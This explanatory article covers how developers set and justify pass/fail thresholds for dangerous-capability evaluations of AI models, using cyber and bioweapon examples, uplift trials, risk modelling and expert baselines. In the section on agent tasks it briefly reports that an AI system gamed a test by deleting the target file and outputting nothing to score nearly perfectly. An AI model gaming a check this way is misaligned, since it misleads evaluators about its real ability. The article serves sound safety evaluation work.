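# Setting Pass/Fail Thresholds for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations and Checking That They Can Be Measured

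## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and what its threshold decides

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before release, and often during training, to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters on its answers or better protection of its files against theft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice at the large AI companies in this industry body, lists the usual subjects: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research done by a model on its own.

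A dangerous-capability evaluation is used to make a yes-or-no decision, so someone has to set the score that counts as a yes. An ordinary benchmark doesn't need this cutoff because it ranks models against each other, and it makes little difference whether one of them scores 61 or 64.

### The main forms

Question sets are the easiest form to run. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that a developer can run automatically. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) object that a model can find the right option by guessing or by eliminating the wrong ones, and then gets the same mark as a model that understands the subject. They are practitioners at Pattern Labs, a company that designs safety evaluations, and they leave testing their advice experimentally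 to future work.

In an agent task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, and works through many steps without help. Cyber evaluations often use capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Such tasks are closer to real misuse than a quiz is, but their scores can also be misleading. Gekker and colleagues recount a case in which a model submitted the correct flag without ever opening the file that held it, because the challenge was in its training data. In another case, a system had to output text identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing and received a nearly perfect score.

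Specialists can also probe a model by hand, which is called red-teaming. They use the model as an attacker might and follow up on whatever looks promising. This takes longer than an automatic test but covers more complicated situations.

Trials with people measure the effect on users directly. Researchers give one group of novices the model, leave another group with ordinary online resources, and compare how well each does at a task that stands in for part of an attack. The uplift is how much better the group with the model does. The Frontier Model Forum considers realistic simulations of this sort the most direct measure of risk widely available, but so demanding that developers may not be able to run them for every model. Even a good trial leaves out part of a real attacker's work, because the organisers provide a goal, materials and a laboratory, all of which the attacker would have to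 find.

Developers therefore tend to start with tests that require few resources and continue only if the results are inconclusive. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may first check whether the new model is weaker in every area than an older model already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, the developer tests it for "bottleneck" skills, which an attack cannot succeed without, such as laboratory techniques that a novice lacks. A simulation of the attack becomes the natural next test only when no bottleneck remains.

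### Elicitation

A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out an ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow kind of task). The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test a version of the model with its refusals reduced, since even attackers with modest resources can often get past refusals in the released version. It also advises them to match their elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant attackers, and to leave a safety margin because users keep finding better techniques after release.

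Even experienced developers can fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Still, a score depends on both the model and the effort put into eliciting its capabilities, so a model that scores below a threshold in March may score above it in September with better elicitation, even if the model hasn't changed.

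### Risk, capability and test thresholds

Three different things go by the name of threshold, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Older industries use them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A test threshold is the score on a particular test that evaluators take as a sign that the model has reached the capability threshold.

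Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm. But they think nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to base decisions on risk thresholds alone, and that a company required to stay under a risk limit would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

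An invented example shows how the levels connect. A company has $150,000 to spend on a cyber evaluation of its new model; this and every other figure in the example is invented. Its risk threshold is that the model must not add more than 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Its analysts guess that criminals would use the model for 20 serious break-in attempts a year that would not otherwise happen, and that one successful break-in in 200 would grow into damage on that scale. If the model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the added risk is roughly

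20 × *p* × 1/200 = *p*/10,

which reaches 1 percentage point when *p* is 10%. The capability threshold follows: a model that, working alone, can get from one infected office computer to the central servers of a well-defended company in at least a tenth of its attempts. The company cannot try this out on real firms. Its engineers build a simulated network, and the test threshold becomes a 10% success rate on that network.

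Each step towards a measurable threshold requires an assumption. If the analysts had guessed 40 attempts a year, the tolerable success rate would have been 5%. If the simulated network is easier to break into than a real one, a score of 10% overstates the danger. Gekker and colleagues also use 10% in their own example, about software developers who attack their employer's critical infrastructure. They set the threshold at code that spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time, but the 10% is a working assumption and is not derived from any level of risk.

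### The developers' frameworks in late 2026

The leading developers have built their safety frameworks on capability thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, lists several, including one for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version required Anthropic to pause if it lacked the safeguards tied to a capability level; since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has presented the more ambitious safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that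 could open unprecedented new ones. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The Frontier Model Forum groups Google's Frontier Safety Framework with these two.

These documents are much more specific about capabilities than about tests. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes version 2 of OpenAI's document for leaving out the details of the capability evaluations. A reader cannot work out from either framework what score would make the company act.

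A developer can declare a capability threshold met when no model has crossed a test threshold. Anthropic counts its threshold for AI research as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing alongside Anthropic's assessment, dated a day earlier, that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

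### Two lines and the zone between them

A single test threshold puts every score on one side or the other, even scores so close to it that luck could have moved them across. Evaluators who distrust such scores can set two lines instead. They take the capability to be absent if the score is below the rule-out line and present if it is above the rule-in line. A score between the lines is inconclusive by itself. The invented company might put its rule-out line at 5% and its rule-in line at 20%. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts would then not need the stronger safeguards, and one that succeeds in 30% would need them. Evaluators would need more evidence to decide about a model that succeeds in 12%.

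British nuclear regulation has a similar gap. Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, which leaves a hundredfold gap.

In AI, thresholds that rule risk out are easier to find than thresholds that rule it in. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk from weapons. If novices using the model still do far worse than a specialist on the key technical tasks, a developer can take this as evidence that those tasks remain a bottleneck. This reasoning assumes that people well short of expert level pose no unacceptable risk. A model that matches the experts on those tasks does not establish that the risk is real, because other obstacles may remain. For a model that clears every known bottleneck, the Forum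 suggests either precautionary safeguards or a fuller simulation of the attack.

Developers have recently had real models fall in the middle zone. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research ability, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had gathered more evidence, run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

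### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluation can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. After a miss, a developer may release a model that can help with a catastrophic attack without the safeguards it needed, and a developer that has published a model's files cannot recall them. According to Gekker and colleagues, false alarms can needlessly limit development and deployment and deprive people of the model's benefits. Over time, people who have seen several false alarms may also stop believing true ones.

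The Frontier Model Forum concludes that developers can err toward sending too many models on for closer assessment, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running another test. That argument is sound for early screening, where a false alarm leads only to the next test. It is weaker at the final decision, where a false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is a heavy burden if the model turns out to have been harmless.

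How cautious to be depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the invented company estimates that a miss would be 50 times as bad (another invented figure). It then does better on average to apply the safeguards whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The company therefore cannot go ahead without safeguards just because nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

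### What makes a threshold usable

Gekker and colleagues set three requirements for a capability threshold. It should be reasonably convenient to measure, so that if the threshold is "high-school level", at least an expert can tell what that means. It should correspond strongly to the threat, with a justification for why a model at that level makes the harm more likely. And it should be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the same results should agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They stress agreement most, and want people to work through their disagreements while designing the evaluation, before there is a result that someone may want to explain away. This is also why they agree with Koessler and colleagues on relying mainly on capability thresholds.

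These demands conflict. A risk threshold is tied as closely as possible to the harm but is very hard to measure. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, is at the other extreme, and developers can compute it easily even during training. In an essay of November 30, 2026, summarised in the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for capability thresholds that all laboratories would share. Two experts who agreed on the text and the method could hardly disagree over the perplexity figure. But the figure does not show whether a model can help a novice to culture a virus, so anyone using it for that purpose needs other evidence that links perplexity to that ability.

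### From a description to a decision

Gekker and colleagues start with the decision the evaluation will inform, then identify the threat and the capability that matters most to it, and set the threshold. They also check that the budget covers the evaluation and that a real test can reach the threshold. The process has six steps, and if either check fails, the evaluators return to the second step.

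1. Describe the danger: who would do what with the model, what harm would follow, and which decision depends on the answer.
2. Quantify it. Choose a test and fix the scores that will count as ruling the capability out or in, before anyone has seen a result.
3. Count the trials. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts may have a true success rate well above or below 10%, and evaluators need enough attempts, or enough human participants, to tell a score at one line from a score at the other.
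4. Cost them. At an invented price of $500 an attempt, the company's $150,000 buys 300 attempts; at $5,000 it buys 30.
5. Check reachability. Give the test to a model or person known to have the capability, as a positive control. If even they stay below the line, a low score from the new model carries no reassurance. The test must also leave room for a weak model to stay below.
6. Decide, by the lines fixed in the second step and by a rule, also fixed beforehand, for a score that lands between them.

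## Turning a description of danger into something measurable

Nobody can test the warning "This AI model could help someone attack a power station" as it stands. The attacker might be a teenager at home or an engineer at the plant, and the help might be one convincing email or a whole attack. Evaluators have to settle these details one at a time before they can write a task and score it, and each choice excludes some dangers from the test. Gekker and colleagues work through most of these choices for a single cyber case.

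### From the decision to the critical capability

Gekker and colleagues' example starts with a decision maker who fears that AI systems could enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure, and who must decide whether to allow a system to be deployed. They first specify how the decision maker will use the results. They assume that experts will analyse the scores before anyone decides, so each score matters less than it would if the verdict were automatic. They also assume that the decision maker cares only about the coming year and one state. If that state has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a scenario about one.

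The next step is the threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI system and against what. Gekker and colleagues limit it to insiders, meaning developers who already work for the infrastructure's operator. This excludes outside hackers and foreign intelligence services. They may well be more dangerous, but the decision maker will learn little about them from a test built for insiders.

A risk scenario makes the threat model concrete by adding details such as the type of target and the time available. The scenario here might be that a programmer at a water company sets out to wipe the servers that run its pumps.

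An attack like this requires many abilities, and few budgets would cover testing them all. Gekker and colleagues recommend concentrating on those that would make a critical difference: bottlenecks, the most difficult parts of the work, and anything that lets an attacker operate on a much larger scale. The programmer can already write software and knows the company's systems, so help with ordinary programming would make little difference. As an insider, he also doesn't need to research the network from outside. He lacks skill in lateral movement, which means getting from a computer he controls to more important ones on the same network. Gekker and colleagues therefore choose to test lateral movement, combined with the ability to keep running malicious code along the way.

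One proposal sets the required level by what would do damage in practice. Basic security software would stop crude malicious code before it harmed a monitored network, so the test should include such software. The proposal suggests products that meet the state's certification for critical infrastructure and that operators use now or will install within a year.

The evaluation now covers much less than the original worry. A system could stay below the threshold for lateral movement and still help an outsider trick an employee into giving up a password. The decision maker would need a separate evaluation for that.

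### The task and the metric

Evaluators can't have a model attack a real water company, so they need a task that stands in for the attack, known as a proxy. Gekker and colleagues use vulnerability research, the search for weaknesses in software, to show how hard it is to write a good proxy. The evaluators give the model code containing a weakness, which it has to exploit to reach a hidden piece of information. If the weakness appeared in the training data, the model may write out a solution from memory. If other people have already published it, the model can look it up online. Cutting off internet access prevents the search but makes the task less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet.

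Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by using held-out tasks, which they keep out of the training data. They can write new tasks or thoroughly alter old ones. Gekker and colleagues suggest that an altered task is different enough if recognising the original would be harder than solving the new version, though they admit that this is difficult to check.

The metric must also fit the threat model. On Cybench, a widely used set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, evaluators can count only complete solutions, so a model that fails at the last step scores zero. They can also split each task into sub-tasks and average the success rate across them. Gekker and colleagues prefer complete solutions when the threat is a model that attacks on its own, and sub-tasks when it is a model that assists a human attacker, who may need help with only one part.

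### Replacing the vague words in a real criterion

The companies' published criteria leave most of these choices open. In 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model met the criterion for them, but it had not established that the model did. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the criterion as covering models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain weapons of mass destruction and deploy them. The current policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, which partly defines that phrase.

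Here is what an evaluator would have to decide for a biological weapon. The replacements in the last column are invented.

| Words in the criterion | What they leave open | A replacement that evaluators could test |
|---|---|---|
| "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | What they studied, how much laboratory practice they have, how many work together | Single people with a biology degree who have never worked in a laboratory |
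| "create/obtain and deploy" | Which part of the work the model helps with | Growing a harmless virus from a standard procedure and correcting mistakes |
| "help" | What these people would use without the model | The same kind of people with a search engine and textbooks, but no AI model |
| "significantly" | The size of the effect and its unit | Twice as many of them finish within eight weeks |

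Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the published cyber thresholds. They criticised words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" because readers can interpret them differently and a company can let their meaning drift as models improve. They also found that frameworks often don't specify the user. Amazon describes a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, but a threshold for "automating attacks against hardened targets" could refer to a novice or an expert. An evaluator who tests only with novices may underestimate what an expert could do with the same model.

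The part of the work being measured also needs to be stated. Ho and Berg note that existing trials of AI help with bioweapons, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, are often text-based. A participant can write an excellent plan in such a trial and still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

What a model is compared with matters even more. Jackson and colleagues object that most frameworks compare a new model with AI models that are already available. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release looks acceptable, even when the total danger has grown a great deal. They want companies to compare models with what people can do without AI. A developer could reply that withholding its model prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally capable one. Both comparisons are useful, but for different decisions. Comparing a model with available ones measures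 how much danger one more release adds, while comparing it with what people can do without AI shows whether society already has a problem.

Defining "significantly" requires a unit as well as a number. A rise in success from 1% to 5% is fivefold but only four percentage points, whereas a rise from 25% to 50% is twofold but 25 points. Few companies define their thresholds in this much detail. Jackson and colleagues cite Magic, an AI company whose threshold describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. But the threshold is met when this attacker has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, so an evaluator would still have to choose the probability.

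### A metric for the invented company

The hypothetical company with $150,000 to spend also starts with a vague description of danger. Its managers want to know whether the new model "significantly helps people without security training to break into company networks". They will release it with ordinary safeguards if it doesn't and add stronger ones if it does.

The analysts focus on criminals who can buy a stolen login but don't know what to do once inside. This excludes skilled hackers and insiders, and assumes that one office computer is already infected. The bottleneck is lateral movement from that computer to the central servers. The earlier plan had a single simulated network, which would have shown only how the model performs on one layout. The engineers now build a set of networks with different layouts and weaknesses, install standard security software on them and keep them unpublished.

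Each task should take a professional about one working day. Human time is a common measure of difficulty in cyber evaluations. Cybench records the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve a task in competition. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses first solve time because models rarely solve a slow task without also solving the quicker ones. But the fastest team isn't typical, and some tasks take hours only because a computer has to try millions of keys. The company therefore asks several ordinary professionals to do each task and subtracts the time they spend waiting for the computer.

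The model works without human help during the evaluation. People without security training could rarely correct its technical mistakes, so its performance alone is a reasonable first estimate of what they could achieve with it. Testing the model alone is also much cheaper than testing human volunteers. The estimate could be too low, because even an untrained person may notice that the model is repeating itself and tell it to try something else.

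An attempt counts as a success only if the model copies a planted file from the central servers; partial progress doesn't count. The metric is the percentage of attempts that succeed, so a model that succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts scores 12%. The engineers also record how far each failed attempt got. A model that regularly reaches the last step deserves closer attention than one that never leaves the first computer, even if both score zero.

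### Linking the capability to harm

This metric measures ability, but the company's risk threshold concerns damage. Jackson and colleagues propose linking the two with Bayesian networks, which engineers already use to estimate the risk of rare events such as ship collisions and chemical accidents. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the ones it influences. For each node, analysts write down how likely each of its states is, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When they learn more about one node, such as from a test result, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

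Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing in which the model's skill with language and the quality of the email filter both affect the final node, whether an employee opens a malicious email. They cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of automated AI phishing emails, about the same as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. But the same study found that an AI model used as a filter caught 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If every email had to pass through such a filter, and those it missed were as persuasive as the rest, employees would click on about 1.5% of the emails sent (0.54 × 0.0275). An evaluator who measured only the model's writing would miss the filter's effect, which accounts for most of the difference in damage here.

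A small network for the invented company shows how a test result changes the estimate. All the figures are invented. Before the test, the analysts believe there is a 20% probability that the model is strong, meaning that it would succeed in 25% of real break-in attempts. Otherwise it is weak and would succeed in 1%. They expect a strong model to cross the test threshold 95% of the time. A weak one would cross it 10% of the time, because the simulated networks may be easier than real ones. If the model crosses, the probability that it is strong becomes

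(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 70%.

The expected success rate in real attempts is then 0.70 × 25% + 0.30 × 1%, or about 18%. Under the company's earlier assumptions of 20 extra attempts a year and one catastrophe for every 200 successes, the model adds about 1.8 percentage points to the yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack, which is above the limit of 1 point. If the model stays below the test threshold, the probability that it is strong falls to 1.4%, and the added risk falls to about 0.13 points.

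The method requires analysts to write down every assumption, so a critic who thinks the simulated networks are much too easy can replace the 10% with a higher figure and see what changes. The numbers still need evidence, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. They conclude that there is not yet a standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

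Several groups have tried asking experts. In their pilot study, Murray and colleagues looked at one step of an attack on a large corporation, in which criminals who have already got in create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the probability of success without an AI model at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks, with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked for each one how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest task their AI model could solve. The experts' estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The results are therefore better evidence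 that the method can work than that the percentages are right.

Later the same year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

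They break the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They assume that the attacker has to complete every step, so the probability of the whole attack is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps).

This formula shows why evaluators look for bottlenecks. If a model raises one step's chance of success from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else, the whole attack becomes five times as likely to succeed. Raising another step's chance from 90% to 100% instead would make the attack only about 11% more likely to succeed.

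For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI models of late 2025 than without AI. But human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because each expert had to make 50 estimates for it. For the rest, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Where they could compare the two methods, the humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The AI model also estimated that AI would reduce the damage from state espionage, which the researchers attribute partly to its unrealistically narrow ranges of uncertainty. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A company can still use this kind of risk model to decide which steps to test.

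*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes two other ways to connect tests with harm. The first, a cyber method, finds the most critical steps in an attack and measures how much AI reduces the cost of carrying them out. Cost is a useful measure when attackers could already succeed but find the attack too expensive to attempt, because a test that recorded only success or failure might show no change. The second comes from Righetti (2025), who combined historical studies, expert estimates and forecasts to estimate the probability and damage of bioterrorism from capability evaluations.

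### Whether the proxy measures the danger

A model that succeeds on a proxy is not necessarily dangerous in the real world. Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight AI companies, and they regard a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk but a high score as highly ambiguous. As with the Frontier Model Forum's bottlenecks, one missing skill is enough to stop an attack, but supplying that skill doesn't remove the other obstacles.

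The invented company's network can express this asymmetry. Suppose its analysts replaced the simulated networks with a quiz on hacking, which a strong model would cross 95% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time. Crossing would raise the probability that the model is strong only from 20% to 28%, because most weak models cross too. Staying below would lower it to 3%, which is far more informative but still not enough to clear the model. The company had decided to apply the safeguards whenever the probability was above about 2%, so it would apply them after either result and could save money by not running the quiz.

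Many real biology tests resemble this quiz. By June 2025, according to Ho and Berg, AI models had overtaken human experts on most of the public ones and were approaching perfect scores. One of them, ProtocolQA, asks the model to find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. Ho and Berg take the Virology Capabilities Test more seriously because it covers practical problems in virologists' laboratory work and is designed so that the answers cannot be found online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If a model outscores them, it is more plausible that it could seriously help amateurs, although Ho and Berg remain wary of inferring real uplift from written questions.

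Sceptics object that such questions leave out the physical skills people learn only by doing experiments, and the need for a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests hardly measure either. They reply that virologists don't generally treat manual skill as more important than other obstacles, that some hard-to-explain know-how isn't physical skill, and that quite a lot of people may already have access to laboratories. They think answering the sceptics probably requires physical trials with human participants. Such trials can overstate the danger by supplying the laboratory, or understate it if they stop after a few weeks when a determined attacker would continue for a year. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions because the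 possibility was hard to rule out.

A low score is reassuring only if three conditions hold. First, the task must measure something the attacker needs. Gekker and colleagues found challenges in a popular hacking competition that involve little more than finding a path through a maze, and a model's failure at these is little evidence of whether it can break into a network. Second, elicitation must have been thorough, because evaluations typically establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Jackson and colleagues note. Third, the attacker must have no easy way around the step. If criminals could hire someone to move through the network for them, a model's failure at lateral movement would offer little protection.

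A high score, on the other hand, could overstate the danger of the invented company's model, because nobody is watching the simulated networks. A real company may have security staff who notice an intruder and disconnect the infected computer. The engineers could add a team of defenders to make a high score more convincing, but each attempt would then cost more, and they could afford fewer attempts.

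## Choosing the pass/fail line

After choosing a task and a metric, evaluators still have to decide what result will make the developer act. They can calculate a threshold score from a tolerable level of risk, set it at the level of human experts, compare the model with what attackers can already do, or ask specialists for a judgment without setting a score. Developers mix these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the company's pre-release tests, contains examples of all four.

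### Calculating it from a tolerable risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that the developer first define a risk threshold, then build risk models that trace how a capability could lead to harm, and finally look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. The invented company used this method to get from 1 percentage point of added yearly risk to a 10% success rate in real break-ins. Koessler and colleagues add that developers mostly ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and neglect how likely this is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

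The company also has to choose how much risk is tolerable, and better risk modelling would not settle that choice. Regulators in other industries have based their limits on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, copied limits from elsewhere or, more rarely, weighed costs against benefits. Copying has produced some agreement on the risk to individuals. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit a person's risk of death to one in a million per year. But the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. In the invented company's formula, the tolerable success rate is proportional to the risk limit, so a limit ten times as strict would lower that rate from 10% to 1%.

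How much a limit covers also matters, because separate limits add up. The US aerospace industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old limits. An AI company that allows itself 1 percentage point of yearly risk from cyberattacks, another from biological weapons and a third from models acting on their own has accepted roughly 3 points in total.

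For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic attributes only one pair of thresholds to an analysis of this kind. They apply to a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some without. According to Anthropic's "threat analysis", uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, as would a raw uplift of 0.8 (apparently a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups' scores). Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4 came close enough to the 2.8 threshold that Anthropic could not rule out the capability. Whether any model could show fivefold uplift depends on how well people score without the model.

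Anthropic doesn't publish the analysis, and the same uplift ratio can mean very different amounts of added risk. Suppose amateurs have a one in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a successful biological attack without AI (an invented figure). An uplift of 2.8 would then add less than 0.02 percentage points. If their chance were one in 100, the same uplift would add 1.8 points. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms.

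The lines also rest on the assumption that better plans on paper mean more successful attacks. Anthropic admits it is unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world. It considers written trials much weaker evidence than realistic ones, but used a similar threshold anyway to be cautious. It withholds some thresholds and results on biological and other such weapons because it considers them sensitive, but says it shares its complete assessment with its outside testers. Those testers may therefore be able to judge the 2.8 and the 5, though other readers can't.

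Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable. A company might keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability has large benefits or because it has good reason to doubt the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also allows a company to set aside the ones it dislikes. One of their remedies is to have separate assessors estimate the risk at each stage of an attack. One person might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a biological agent and another how much it helps with releasing the agent, so that nobody can adjust the total to a convenient figure.

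### Setting it at expert performance

Evaluators can set the pass/fail line at the performance of human experts, which they can measure. The reasoning is that a novice becomes more dangerous once a model can supply knowledge that previously took years of training.

Anthropic based its thresholds for three biology tests on expert or human performance. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the threshold is 22.1%, the average score for expert virologists. Even experts score low because an answer earns a mark only if it includes every correct option and no wrong ones. For another test, staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and a model has to match or beat people with relevant doctorates on more than 80% of them, or at least 27. On LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of laboratory biology, the threshold is human-level performance on all four of the task sets Anthropic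 chose.

Claude Opus 4 crossed the first of these thresholds but not the other two. It outscored the virologists, but it beat the experts on only 17 of the 33 questions, and Anthropic considered the marking of those questions unreliable. On LAB-Bench it reached the human level in three task sets and fell far short in the fourth, which tests the interpretation of figures. Requiring all four makes sense if an attacker needs the model for all four, but the model's weakness with figures won't stop an attacker who can read them himself. The 27-question threshold has the same problem, because a model could beat the experts on the 26 questions that matter most to an attacker and still miss it.

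An expert line can also become useless within one generation of models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already scored above the 22.1% line on the virology test, so Anthropic considered the test saturated. Models now score too high for it to rule anything out.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise Anthropic for defining its red lines in terms of human expertise. They regard virtually all current safeguards as unreliable and want thresholds well below the expert level, for example halfway to it, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. On the virology test, halfway from zero to the expert score would be about 11%. Halfway is a rule of thumb, and they offer no calculation to show that it is low enough.

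Sometimes nobody has measured how well experts do on a test. Anthropic also used a set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers guessed that experts would score about 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had apparently already exceeded that. Anthropic set no clear threshold and treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that the new model lacked the capability. It warned that comparing each model with the previous one can hide when models cross an important threshold, so it did not count the test as strong evidence.

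### Comparing the model with what attackers can already do

If attackers can do just as well without a model, releasing it adds little danger. Some developers therefore define their thresholds by how much a model improves on existing methods. Jackson and colleagues found two clear examples in cybersecurity. Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs a malicious expert to discover a new vulnerability or break critical infrastructure. Meta's threshold is a model that automatically finds and exploits vulnerabilities that would take teams of human experts a month or more on average, and does so quickly or for much less than the black-market price.

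Cost thresholds can give a different answer from success rates. Suppose a criminal expert normally spends $200,000 on each new vulnerability, so that Magic's line would be $20,000. A model that costs $1,000 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time finds one for every $10,000 spent. It crosses the line easily, even though it fails nine times out of ten. (These prices are invented, and they leave out the expert's time in checking the failures.)

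Comparing a model with existing methods is difficult because those methods improve. If criminals already use AI, black-market prices may fall, and the next model will have to be even cheaper to cross Meta's line. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers disagree about what to compare a model with. Some use human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others use their own previous model or their competitors' models. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows unnoticed.

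If each new model is 20% more useful to attackers than the one before, the sixth is about three times as useful as the starting point (1.2⁶ ≈ 3.0). A company that compares each model only with its predecessor would find just a 20% increase each time. Anthropic avoided this problem for biological and similar weapons by measuring success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Against a fixed baseline like that, the sixth model in this example would exceed a limit of 2.8 times the baseline.

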